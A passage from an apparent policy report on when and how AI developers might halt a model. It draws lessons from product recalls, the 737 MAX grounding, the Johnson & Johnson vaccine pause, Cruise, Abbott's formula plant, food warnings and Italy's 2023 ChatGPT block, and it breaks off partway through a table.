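Managers can also react too strongly. Mukherjee, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described a study of how device makers respond to reports from users. Surprisingly, companies were more likely to underreact when the reports had a high signal-to-noise ratio, which should have made them easier to act on. They were more likely to overreact when the reports described severe harm. Managers seem to respond more to vivid cases than to consistent ones. An AI developer might therefore give too little attention to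 a steady stream of similar, undramatic reports about a model and too much to one frightening transcript.

### The recalls that never happen

All of the timing studies leave out defects that never led to a recall. Suppose two companies each sell 100 products with a dangerous defect, and one recalls 80 of them while the other recalls 20. The second company has caused more harm but looks safer because it has fewer recalls. If it issues those 20 recalls promptly, its average delay will also be short, because the 80 defects it ignored have no recall date and aren't counted in the average.

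Even a simple count of recalls is ambiguous, because a rise could mean that products are getting worse or that companies are getting more honest. Astvansh and colleagues list several ways researchers have interpreted a recall, including as a sign of low quality, an act of social responsibility, and evidence that a company has or hasn't learned from past mistakes.

Missed recalls sometimes come to light when a regulator intervenes. In 2010 the FDA sanctioned Johnson & Johnson for failing to issue a timely recall after numerous complaints about several products. Unnecessary recalls are no easier to identify. Ball, Shah and Donohue cite Toyota's recall of almost ten million vehicles between 2008 and 2010 as a possible example, but nobody could have judged this with any confidence until several investigations, including NASA's, had finished.

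Researchers can partly work around the gap by comparing decisions that leave managers different amounts of choice, as in the drug study, but they can't recover the missing recalls. Any list of halted AI models has the same bias, because outsiders notice when a service disappears but seldom hear when a company considers halting one and decides to keep it running.

### Why companies avoid recalling first

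Carmakers tend to issue recalls in clusters. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee et al., 2022) studied 3,117 recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as with earthquakes and their aftershocks. The model separates recalls that start a cluster from those that follow.

It placed 73% of the recalls in clusters. A new cluster began after 16 days without a recall. On average, clusters lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls besides the leading one. The fall in share price was as much as 67% larger for leading recalls than for the ones that followed. Companies that quickly followed the leader had the smallest falls, and the leader's fall was larger when more time had passed since the last cluster.

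These penalties give a carmaker with a known defect a reason to wait until a competitor announces a recall, then quickly announce its own. But the clusters alone don't prove that companies do this. Recalls may also cluster because several carmakers bought the same faulty part, as happened with Takata's airbag inflators, or because a regulator pressed the whole industry at once. A Hawkes process can show that one recall tends to come soon after another, but not whether the second company had been waiting for a competitor to act or had just learned of the defect from the competitor's announcement.

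The incentive to wait would be strong in AI, where a handful of companies sell the leading models and a single bypass may work on several of them. The first company to halt would get the press coverage and lose customers to competitors whose models have the same flaw. Companies could delay less if a deadline started when they received the evidence rather than when they reached their own conclusion.

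### What a recall costs the company

Economists usually estimate the cost of a recall with an event study, which compares the company's share price around the announcement with the price expected from overall market movements. The difference reflects all the costs that investors expect from the news, including lawsuits and lost customers.

It also misses whatever investors already expected. Let K be the cost of a recall and p the probability that investors gave it beforehand. The share price already reflects an expected loss of p·K, so when the recall happens the price falls only by

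(1 − p)·K

Drug recalls are rare for any one company, so p is close to zero and the fall is close to the full cost. In the years Jarrell and Peltzman studied, the big carmakers each had two or three major recalls a year, or about one in every ten two-week periods. That puts p at about 0.1, so a fall of 1.6% implies a cost of about 1.8%.

At a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Jarrell and Peltzman presented a study of 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982, most of them large or dangerous. The companies lost an average of 6.1% of their market value in the two weeks around the news of a recall. Direct costs, such as destroying the bad batches, averaged only 0.5% of market value.

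| Type of drug recall | Number | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| No story in the *Wall Street Journal*, product stayed on sale | 14 | −3.8% |
| Story in the *Wall Street Journal*, product stayed on sale | 13 | −6.4% |
| Product withdrawn indefinitely | 5 | −12.2% |

*Share prices relative to the market over ten trading days, as reported by Jarrell and Peltzman.*

In the last two rows, a halt cost twice as much as a partial measure, but the withdrawn products also had the most alarming defects, and two of the five cases concern a single contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield. The share price fell because of the defect as well as the withdrawal. A company that had kept selling such a product would have saved the cost of withdrawing it but still faced the lawsuits.

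For the same reason, none of these figures can be used as c, the hourly cost of a halt in the decision rule. They combine the cost of the recall with the cost of the problem that prompted it. They also leave out customers' losses, which would be a large part of c for a widely used AI model.

Jarrell and Peltzman could not account for most of the gap between shareholders' losses and direct costs. For the Dalkon Shield, they added up the legal costs and projected future ones, reaching a total of $38 million, while the manufacturer, A. H. Robins, lost about $150 million in market value. They concluded that the fall in market value reflected lost goodwill. But the lawsuits drove Robins to file for bankruptcy in 1985, so investors had, if anything, been too optimistic.

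In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic later fitted a model to recalls and share prices and estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In the model, customers take a recall as a sign that the company has been careless. The company's prices and value drop, then recover steadily until its next defect.

The results for cars are much more fragile. Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost an average of 1.6% across 116 recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981, or about $200 for each recalled car. General Motors actually spent roughly $35 a car on recalls in 1982. Oddly, larger recalls did not cost shareholders more. Jarrell and Peltzman attributed this to their crude measure of size, the number of cars recalled, since some repairs cost $10 and others $1,000.

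In 1988, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined how automobile recalls from 1975 to 1981 affected stock prices. According to Stephan (2018), *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, they corrected some of the data and dropped recalls within 120 days of another, because the effect of one recall can contaminate the estimate for the next. That left 29 of the original 63 recalls. The average fall in stock price shrank from 2.48% to 0.31%, which was not statistically significant, and only one recall had a significant effect by itself.

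A sample of 29 can't rule out a moderate loss. If share prices were as noisy as in the original, larger sample, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a 2% loss to a small gain. Stephan's own study is an undergraduate thesis, but it covers 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average effect was again indistinguishable from zero. By then investors may have come to expect car recalls, which would raise p and shrink the visible fall in share prices without making recalls any cheaper.

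Gerard Butters of the FTC, commenting on Jarrell and Peltzman's paper, thought that the stock market might be overreacting. He also warned against concluding that costly recalls make companies careful. Recalls that regulators ordered on a whim would be just as expensive but wouldn't improve quality. Companies will take more care only if recalls result from real defects. If outsiders punish an AI developer equally for a well-founded halt and for a breach it ignored, the punishment gives it no reason to halt.

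### Losses at companies that recalled nothing

Jarrell and Peltzman found that companies lost value when a competitor issued a recall, although they might have been expected to gain. Other drug companies lost about 1.2% of their value in the two weeks around a recall. Other carmakers lost about 1%, and in the years after 1974 they lost almost as much as the company that issued the recall.

Butters thought the total loss implausible, because if each of the 32 drug recalls had permanently taken 1% off the value of the whole industry, investors would have lost more than a quarter of their money. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that recalls hurt competitors. Hoffer and colleagues found that car recalls had no significant effect on competing carmakers. Dranove and Olsen (1994) found that the losses from drug recalls in the 1970s and 1980s fell only on the manufacturer of the recalled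 drug.

Dranove and Olsen found that share prices fell across the industry just before 1962, when Congress tightened drug regulation. Sales of other drugs did not fall, and European companies with little American business were unaffected, so investors seem to have feared new rules more than lost sales.

| Study | Recalls | Recalling company | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 32 of drugs, 1974–82 | −6.1% | −1.2% |
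| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 of cars, 1967–81 | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of cars, 1975–81 | −0.3%, not significant | No significant effect |
| Stephan | 201 of cars, 1980–2016 | +0.3%, not significant | Not measured |
| Dranove and Olsen | Drugs, 1970s and 1980s | Loss | No loss |

In the largest sample, however, recalling companies lost value and their competitors briefly gained. That sample, from *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, covers 1,460 recalls of many kinds of product between 1990 and 2014.

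Freedman and colleagues studied how customers, rather than investors, responded to the wave of toy recalls in 2007. In the version of their paper published in 2012, they counted 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007. More than half of the toy recalls involved lead, and 95% involved toys made in China. They used purchase records from a large consumer panel to track sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007.

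Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. In the categories where a company had recalled toys, its sales were about 30% lower. Sales of its other kinds of toys showed no extra loss. Customers seem to have judged by the type of toy and the industry, and many may not have known which company made which toy.

Every manufacturer was selling to the same worried parents that Christmas, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The weakening economy may also have reduced toy sales, though book sales held steady and video game sales rose. A government survey recorded higher household spending on toys and games than a year earlier, but it covered a broader category and measured dollars instead of units, so parents could have bought fewer, more expensive toys. The 25% fall coincided with the recalls, which probably caused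 part of it.

The toy case also suggests that losses spread when companies share a source of risk. Lead paint was a risk for any company that used the same suppliers and methods, so one company's recall was evidence that others might have the same problem. Similarly, if a bypass exploited a training method common to all leading AI models, customers might reasonably lose confidence in every provider. A stolen password at one company is little evidence of a problem at its competitors, who could expect to gain customers from the halt.

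### Whether recalls prevent harm

A car recall protects only the people who bring their cars in. Owners are entitled to a free repair but have no duty to get one. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (Pagiavlas, Kalaignanam and colleagues, 2021) cites an NHTSA estimate that 40% of the recalled vehicles on the road remain unrepaired. In 2020, carmakers issued 786 recalls covering nearly 32 million vehicles. Jarrell and Peltzman found that the share of owners who responded ranged from a third to nearly all, depending on the recall.

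Freedman and colleagues found that 78% of the toys recalled in 2007 were no longer actively being sold when the recall came. Removing them from stores therefore did little, and any benefit depended on parents finding the toys at home.

Even a high completion rate doesn't show that a recall prevented injuries, because the defect may have been unlikely to hurt anyone. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, came closer to measuring this effect, using 459 yearly observations of 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011. When a make recalled more vehicles, it later had fewer injuries and recalls. Better reliability in later cars explained part of the improvement, which suggests that companies had learned from the recall.

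The result is encouraging, but chance could produce something like it, because a make that has an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next, regardless of what its engineers do. Large recalls may also prompt other changes, such as closer attention from regulators. The part of the effect that comes from learning benefits future customers, and doesn't measure how many people were spared harm by repairs to the original defect.

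The costs of recalls are no better documented than the benefits. The Cato Institute's *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public*, an article sceptical of recalls, pointed out that NHTSA had estimated that its safety standards added $839 to the price of an average 2001 car, but had no such estimate for carrying out recalls. Without reliable figures for both costs and benefits, nobody can say whether regulators demand too many recalls or too few.

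Users of a served AI model hold no copies of it, so low recall completion rates are a problem only for published weights. Some car recalls are now similar to halting a served model, because the carmaker can send a software repair over the internet.

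## Suspended aircraft, vaccines, robotaxis and food, and how they returned

For a few well-known suspensions, investigators later reconstructed what the company or regulator knew on the day it decided, and regulators published their conditions for the product's return.

| Case | Who stopped it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | National aviation regulators | 20 months in the United States |
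| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | American health agencies, by recommendation | 10 days |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | California, then the company | Driverless service never returned |
| Abbott infant-formula plant, 2022 | The company, during an inspection | Three and a half months |
| Tomatoes, 2008 | American food regulator, by public warning | About six weeks |
| Spanish cucumbers, 2011 | Hamburg's health authority, by public warning | Five days |

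### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots raised it.

Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure. This partial measure was meant to keep the planes flying safely while Boeing redesigned the software. In late November a Boeing official told an American pilots' union that the redesign might take about six weeks.

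On 3 December FAA engineers estimated that without new software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life, even with the new procedure in force (House Transportation Committee, *Final Committee Report*). The FAA let the plane keep flying. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the agency later said it had used the estimate to validate its order to pilots.

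The estimate of fifteen crashes assumed 4,800 planes flying for 30 years with no repair. In December 2018 airlines had only a few hundred, and the FAA expected a repair by July. If the risk was the same for every plane in every year, the estimate equals one crash per 9,600 plane-years. A fleet of 350 would fly about 200 plane-years in seven months, so the chance of another crash before the repair was roughly 2%. Given that risk, a regulator could reasonably have preferred the partial measure to grounding.

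The figure depended on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly when MCAS misfired. If one in ten had failed to, the chance of another crash by July would have been nearly 20%, and if half had failed, a crash would have been more likely than not. The pilots' success rate corresponds to the share of the harm that the partial measure removes in the decision rule, and the FAA had little data on it.

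In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the same malfunction in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react in four seconds. One simulator session can't establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to doubt that the rate was 1%. Boeing mentioned the session in at least six internal documents, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

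The estimate may also not have reached the people who could have acted on it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes in the five months after the crash, which took the fleet to 387. Stopping deliveries until the repair was ready would have limited the danger without grounding any planes already in service.

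### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for doing the same.

The regulators had much the same facts but placed the burden of proof differently. After two similar crashes of a new plane within five months, most of them stopped flights until someone could explain the similarity. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before grounding the plane. Some of its own engineers recommended grounding, according to a report by the Oregon television station KTVZ on a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Other data suggested that the two crashes involved different systems, and senior officials decided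 to wait for more data.

The evidence came on 13 March. Refined satellite data showed that the two planes had followed similar paths, and a part from the wreckage showed that the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon. The three-day wait caused no deaths. The harm came from the earlier decision, between November and March, to rely on pilots rather than ground the fleet.

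The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its own process, which deliberately gives engineers wide discretion. HSToday, a security news site, reports that he asked the agency to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the FAA uses the same risk assessment method for other airliners, both to decide whether a plane is unsafe and to choose a remedy. The academies' panel made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel.

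### What the plane needed before it could fly again

Boeing had expected the repair to take six weeks, but the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. As with recalls, this total includes both the cost of the halt and the cost of the defect.

The FAA (2020) listed seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never further than pilots can correct by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also had to repair the warning that the two sensors disagreed, which worked on fewer than 20% of planes when it should have worked on all of them.

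The sixth issue, which had played no part in either crash, was an extremely unlikely computer fault that Boeing and the FAA found while reviewing the whole system. It could also push the nose down, and pilots would have to correct it quickly. In 2018, the FAA had relied on crews to carry out an emergency procedure quickly. It now required that a safe landing after any foreseeable failure of this kind not depend on how fast they did so.

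Testing on real aircraft uncovered more problems. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test plane failed to start properly with the new software, which had worked in simulators. Boeing also found and moved wiring that broke separation rules in about a dozen places. An AI developer that tests a patched safeguard only against the attack that defeated it would miss faults like these.

After the design was approved, airlines still had to modify each plane, test its sensors and make what the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* calls an operational readiness flight before the plane could return to service. American airline pilots had to complete special training. Each country then decided for itself whether to lift its ban.

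The FAA had previously let Boeing's staff certify parts of its designs. This time it made every finding itself, using more than 40 staff and 60,000 hours of work. It also had the changes reviewed by a panel of experts who had played no part in the original approval. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA had relied on a misleading figure for that reaction time in the original approval.

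### Ten days without one vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cited six cases of a rare blood clot in the brain after more than 6.8 million doses, which is less than one case per million doses.

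The signal was stronger than the number of cases suggests, because the patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Doctors in Europe had just described the same unusual combination after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which works in a similar way, and their reports provided partly independent evidence of a problem.

With the pause, the CDC also urgently warned doctors not to give these patients heparin, the usual treatment for clots. Without the pause, a warning about six cases might have received much less attention.

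By 21 April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, including some with clots in other parts of the body. Of the 15 patients, 13 were women aged 18 to 49, three had died and four were still in intensive care. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how the CDC's outside advisers weighed these cases against the illness the vaccine would prevent.

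| Per million doses given to | COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men aged 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

*Estimates for the month after the pause, as reported by MacNeil and colleagues.*

The vaccine's risks and benefits were close only for younger women. About one in five clotting patients had died by then, so seven cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. Those women could also choose another vaccine, and the health agencies knew of no such cases after vaccination with the two other brands available in the United States.

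The advisers could have restricted the vaccine to people aged 50 and over. The model predicted that this would reduce clotting cases over six months from 26 to two, but would prevent at most 257 COVID-19 deaths, compared with 586 to 1,435 if all adults could receive it. On 23 April they voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the FDA added a warning about clots. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

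Even a short halt did harm. The model's range works out at roughly three to eight deaths prevented per day of vaccination, although some of the people turned away will have taken another brand or come back later. The halt mainly hurt people with the fewest alternatives, because most state and local vaccination programmes had been saving the single-dose vaccine for those who were hard to reach a second time, such as homeless and housebound people.

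The agencies brought the vaccine back after measuring how often the clots occurred, learning who was most at risk and telling doctors how to treat them. They had not changed the vaccine and did not fully understand how it caused the clots. But in December 2021 the same advisers recommended the other two vaccines over this one, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted it to adults who could not or would not take another.

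### Did the pause damage confidence?

The first polls gave conflicting results on how the pause affected willingness to be vaccinated. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% six days into it. In one survey, about half of unvaccinated people said they had become less likely to take any COVID-19 vaccine. In another, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, and only a minority of the rest had become less willing.

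Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of how the pause affected vaccine hesitancy, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, using daily surveys of 56,193 unvaccinated American adults. They found that the share who were hesitant or opposed was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then levelled off. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

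That trend is hard to interpret because people who wanted the vaccine were getting it and leaving the group, so the hesitant share of those who remained would have grown even if nobody had changed their mind. The survey also had no comparison group, and only about one in 17 of the internet users who saw the invitation took part. Among Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling but began to rise during the pause. The overall average does not show that reversal, which looks more like an effect of the pause than the overall trend does.

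Some European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the two groups and found no significant difference in how many people later got vaccinated, either with that vaccine or with any COVID-19 vaccine. But people in countries that did not pause could still read about the pauses elsewhere. If the news put them off too, the comparison would not show that effect. Use of the AstraZeneca vaccine did decline in both groups.

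Together, the studies suggest that a short, openly explained halt hurts the halted product far more than its category. For an AI company, that would mean losing users to competitors more than driving people away from AI.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ran the same driving software in every car and could take the whole fleet off the road at once. Of the cases here, its physical setup is the most like that of an AI model that a developer serves from its own computers.

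On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was a safety feature designed to clear the road after a collision.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed the cars. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to show all of it, but that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. They also found that staff had relied on the video instead of describing what happened. The DMV learned about the dragging from another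 agency more than a week later.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The order applied only in California, so Cruise could have kept driving in Texas and Arizona, but it stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled all 950 cars by updating their software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

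The flaw was rare and quick to repair. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash could cause serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. The suspension outlasted the repair because regulators depend on a company's own reports to judge how dangerous its product is. Once the DMV found that Cruise had left out the worst part of a crash, it had reason to doubt the company's other safety claims, including those about the repair.

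The DMV set no date for the suspension to end and said Cruise would have to meet its requirements first. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise returned to the roads with human drivers and then with supervised automated cars, but it never carried passengers without a driver again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. Passengers in San Francisco lost little, because a competitor, Waymo, already offered driverless rides there.

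### A necessary halt that emptied the shelves

Parents who relied on Abbott's infant formula had far fewer alternatives. The company supplied about 40% of the American market, much of it from its plant in Sturgis, Michigan. Tariffs and labelling rules kept most foreign formula out. About half of all formula went to families through a federal nutrition programme in which each state buys mainly from one manufacturer.

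In October 2021 a former employee sent the FDA a complaint about falsified records and poor hygiene at Abbott's infant formula plant in Sturgis. Copies addressed to senior officials got lost in the agency's mailroom, and staff did not interview the former employee until late December. Inspectors arrived on 31 January 2022 and found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns, at several places in the plant. On 17 February Abbott recalled several powdered formulas and stopped production.

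The agency knew of four infants who had fallen ill after drinking formula from the plant, two of whom died. It never established that the formula caused the illnesses. Scientists could sequence bacteria from only two of the infants, and neither sample matched those from the plant. Stopping production was still justified, because the bacterium was present where workers made food for newborns, and waiting for proof would have put more babies at risk.

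The shortage took weeks to develop because shops and warehouses still held stock. By early May, 43% of formula products were out of stock, according to the retail data firm Datasembly. This figure counts missing products, and the total amount of formula sold fell by less. Children with allergies or metabolic disorders who could tolerate only one or two formulas suffered most, and hospitals in Tennessee and South Carolina admitted several who had become ill without theirs. An AI service has no such stock, so a halt affects users immediately.

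The government responded by relaxing its import rules and flying in formula from Europe. The FDA also made an exception to the halt by letting Abbott release some withheld specialist formula to families with no safe alternative. Abbott released it case by case, after doctors had weighed the risk of infection against the risk of going without. An exemption is much safer for formula than for an AI model under attack, because attackers, unlike bacteria, look for exemptions.

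To reopen the plant, Abbott agreed in a May 2022 court settlement to clean it, hire an outside expert to oversee its hygiene plan, test for bacteria, and stop production and tell the FDA if it found contamination. Abbott restarted production on 4 June with the specialist formulas. Less than two weeks later, a storm flooded the plant and closed it until 1 July. Abbott did not resume making its main brand there until late August.

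The shortage happened mostly because supply had become concentrated over the decades before anyone found bacteria. Officials looked for substitutes only after the halt began. If they had arranged the imports in advance, they could have stopped the plant just as quickly and done much less harm.

### Tomatoes and cucumbers

Halting the wrong product causes losses and leaves the real danger in place. In June 2008 the FDA warned Americans not to eat several common kinds of raw tomato because of a *Salmonella* outbreak. Sick people were more likely than healthy people to report having eaten tomatoes. But many of the sick had eaten them in salsa and similar dishes that also contained hot peppers, which people are less likely to remember.

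New cases kept appearing after the tomato warning. Investigators compared recipes from restaurants where groups of people had fallen ill and found that jalapeño peppers fitted the pattern better than tomatoes. In July the FDA found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño and lifted the warning, about six weeks after extending it nationwide. Investigators never found the strain on a tomato, though they could not rule out that tomatoes had played some part early on. Florida's tomato growers put their losses at about $100 million. More than 1,400 people had confirmed infections, and peppers had stayed on sale throughout the warning.

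Three years later, Germany had a much deadlier outbreak, caused by *E. coli*. On 26 May 2011 Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found dangerous *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain. On 31 May further tests showed that it was a different strain from the one in the patients. The first test had correctly detected a harmful bacterium but had not established that it caused the outbreak. By 10 June investigators had traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in northern Germany. About 3,800 people fell ill in Germany and more than 50 died.

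Spanish growers estimated that they lost €200 million a week as sales of their vegetables collapsed across Europe. That estimate may be high, because the growers were seeking compensation. Sales did not recover immediately after Hamburg withdrew its accusation. The European Union set aside €210 million to compensate growers in its member countries.

Neither warning was plainly unreasonable when officials gave it. People were dying in Germany, and a few weeks of lost cucumber sales is a minor loss if the cucumbers might be the cause. Hamburg could have reduced the damage by saying it had not yet matched the strain. An AI developer can make a similar mistake if it finds a real bypass during an attack and assumes the attackers used it. It may then halt one model while the attackers continue through a stolen password or a different model.

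### What the conditions for return have in common

Unlike the trading halts of March 2020, none of these suspensions ended on a fixed timetable. Officials required evidence that the danger was gone, that it was smaller than the harm of continuing the suspension, or that it had never been in the suspended product.

How a product returned to use depended on whether anyone could repair it. Boeing and Abbott had to remove the hazard. Nobody could remove the clotting risk from the vaccine, so the health agencies measured it, warned people and let them choose. That is rarely an option after an AI security failure. Publicity doesn't raise the rate of blood clots, but a bypass spreads once attackers learn that it works, so a rate measured during a halt would be out of date soon after service resumed.

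Where there was a repair, regulators did not rely on the company's word that it worked. The FAA made its own findings, the court required Abbott to employ an outside expert, and California kept the decision on Cruise's permits for itself. They also looked beyond the original fault, which is why the 737 MAX came back with new wiring. Return was also gradual. Boeing's planes returned one by one, Abbott started with specialist formulas, and Cruise started with human drivers. A gradual return limits the damage if the repair fails, and it restores service first to the people who need it most or where a mistake does the least harm.

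Such thorough conditions take time to meet, and how long users can wait depends on their alternatives. Airlines had other planes to fly during the 20-month grounding, but parents needed formula much sooner, and the FDA was making exceptions within three months.

### What famous cases leave out

These cases are well known because of how they ended, so they are a poor guide to how often a given decision turns out well. The FAA's risk estimate of December 2018 looks damning because a second plane crashed. If the agency has left other aircraft in service on similar estimates and nothing happened before the repair, few people will have heard of them. Without a count of those decisions, nobody can tell whether grounding every plane with such an estimate would save many lives or mostly strand passengers.

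A justified halt can look like a false alarm forever, because it prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX in November 2018, the second crash would not have happened. Critics would have pointed to billions of dollars in losses and to a single accident that officials were then calling a one-off.

The food warnings are unusual because laboratories could eventually identify the right strain. In many suspensions, the cause is never established so clearly. Abbott still disputes that its formula made anyone ill, and an AI developer that halts a model after a suspicious burst of requests may never learn who sent them or why.

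## What users lose when an AI service disappears

The decision rule for a halt depends on c, the hourly cost of stopping the service, and much of that cost falls on users. Researchers have estimated parts of this cost from times when ChatGPT suddenly became unavailable, for four weeks in Italy and during shorter outages elsewhere. Their estimates for programmers range from no overall loss to a halving of one kind of output. Most of the data come from 2023, when far fewer people relied on AI at work.

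### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chats. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Garante's reasons were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training models on it, gave out inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy the day after the order.

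The Garante set out its conditions for return on 11 April, in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
- show Italian users that notice when they signed up or came back
- let anyone in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of their data
- correct or erase false information about people
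- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- give users a way to keep their own data out of training
- ask users' ages and turn away minors

OpenAI could restore the service before meeting two more requirements, a publicity campaign by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. It restored access on 28 April after it had "addressed or clarified" the authority's concerns, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy spokesperson says* (2023).

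These conditions were specific and had deadlines, and outsiders could check most of them. But none concerned the fault that had exposed the chats, which OpenAI had already patched. A child could also pass the age check by typing a false age.

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case belonged with the Irish regulator, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

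### What happened to programmers' output

The block on ChatGPT in Italy cut off users there as completely as a worldwide halt would have, while users in neighbouring countries kept access. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records every public action, so economists could use it to compare the two groups.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the first results within weeks. Among programmers who named an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of software) on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2% for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and programmers who named no organisation showed no effect.

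Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people had lost time looking for ways around the block. On the first working day after the block began, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than an estimate based on other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week.

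Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first one and covered more than four times as many programmers. It found no significant change in overall output. Programmers were about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug. Those with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought ChatGPT's faulty code might have been slowing these programmers down, but could not rule out that ChatGPT had distracted them instead.

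*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for 16 weeks and found that their output fell 6.4% during the ban. Output fell 15.2% among the newest quarter of users but did not change significantly among more experienced users.

| Study | Compared with | Period | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Austria and France | Two working days before and after, then three more | Releases down by half for two days |
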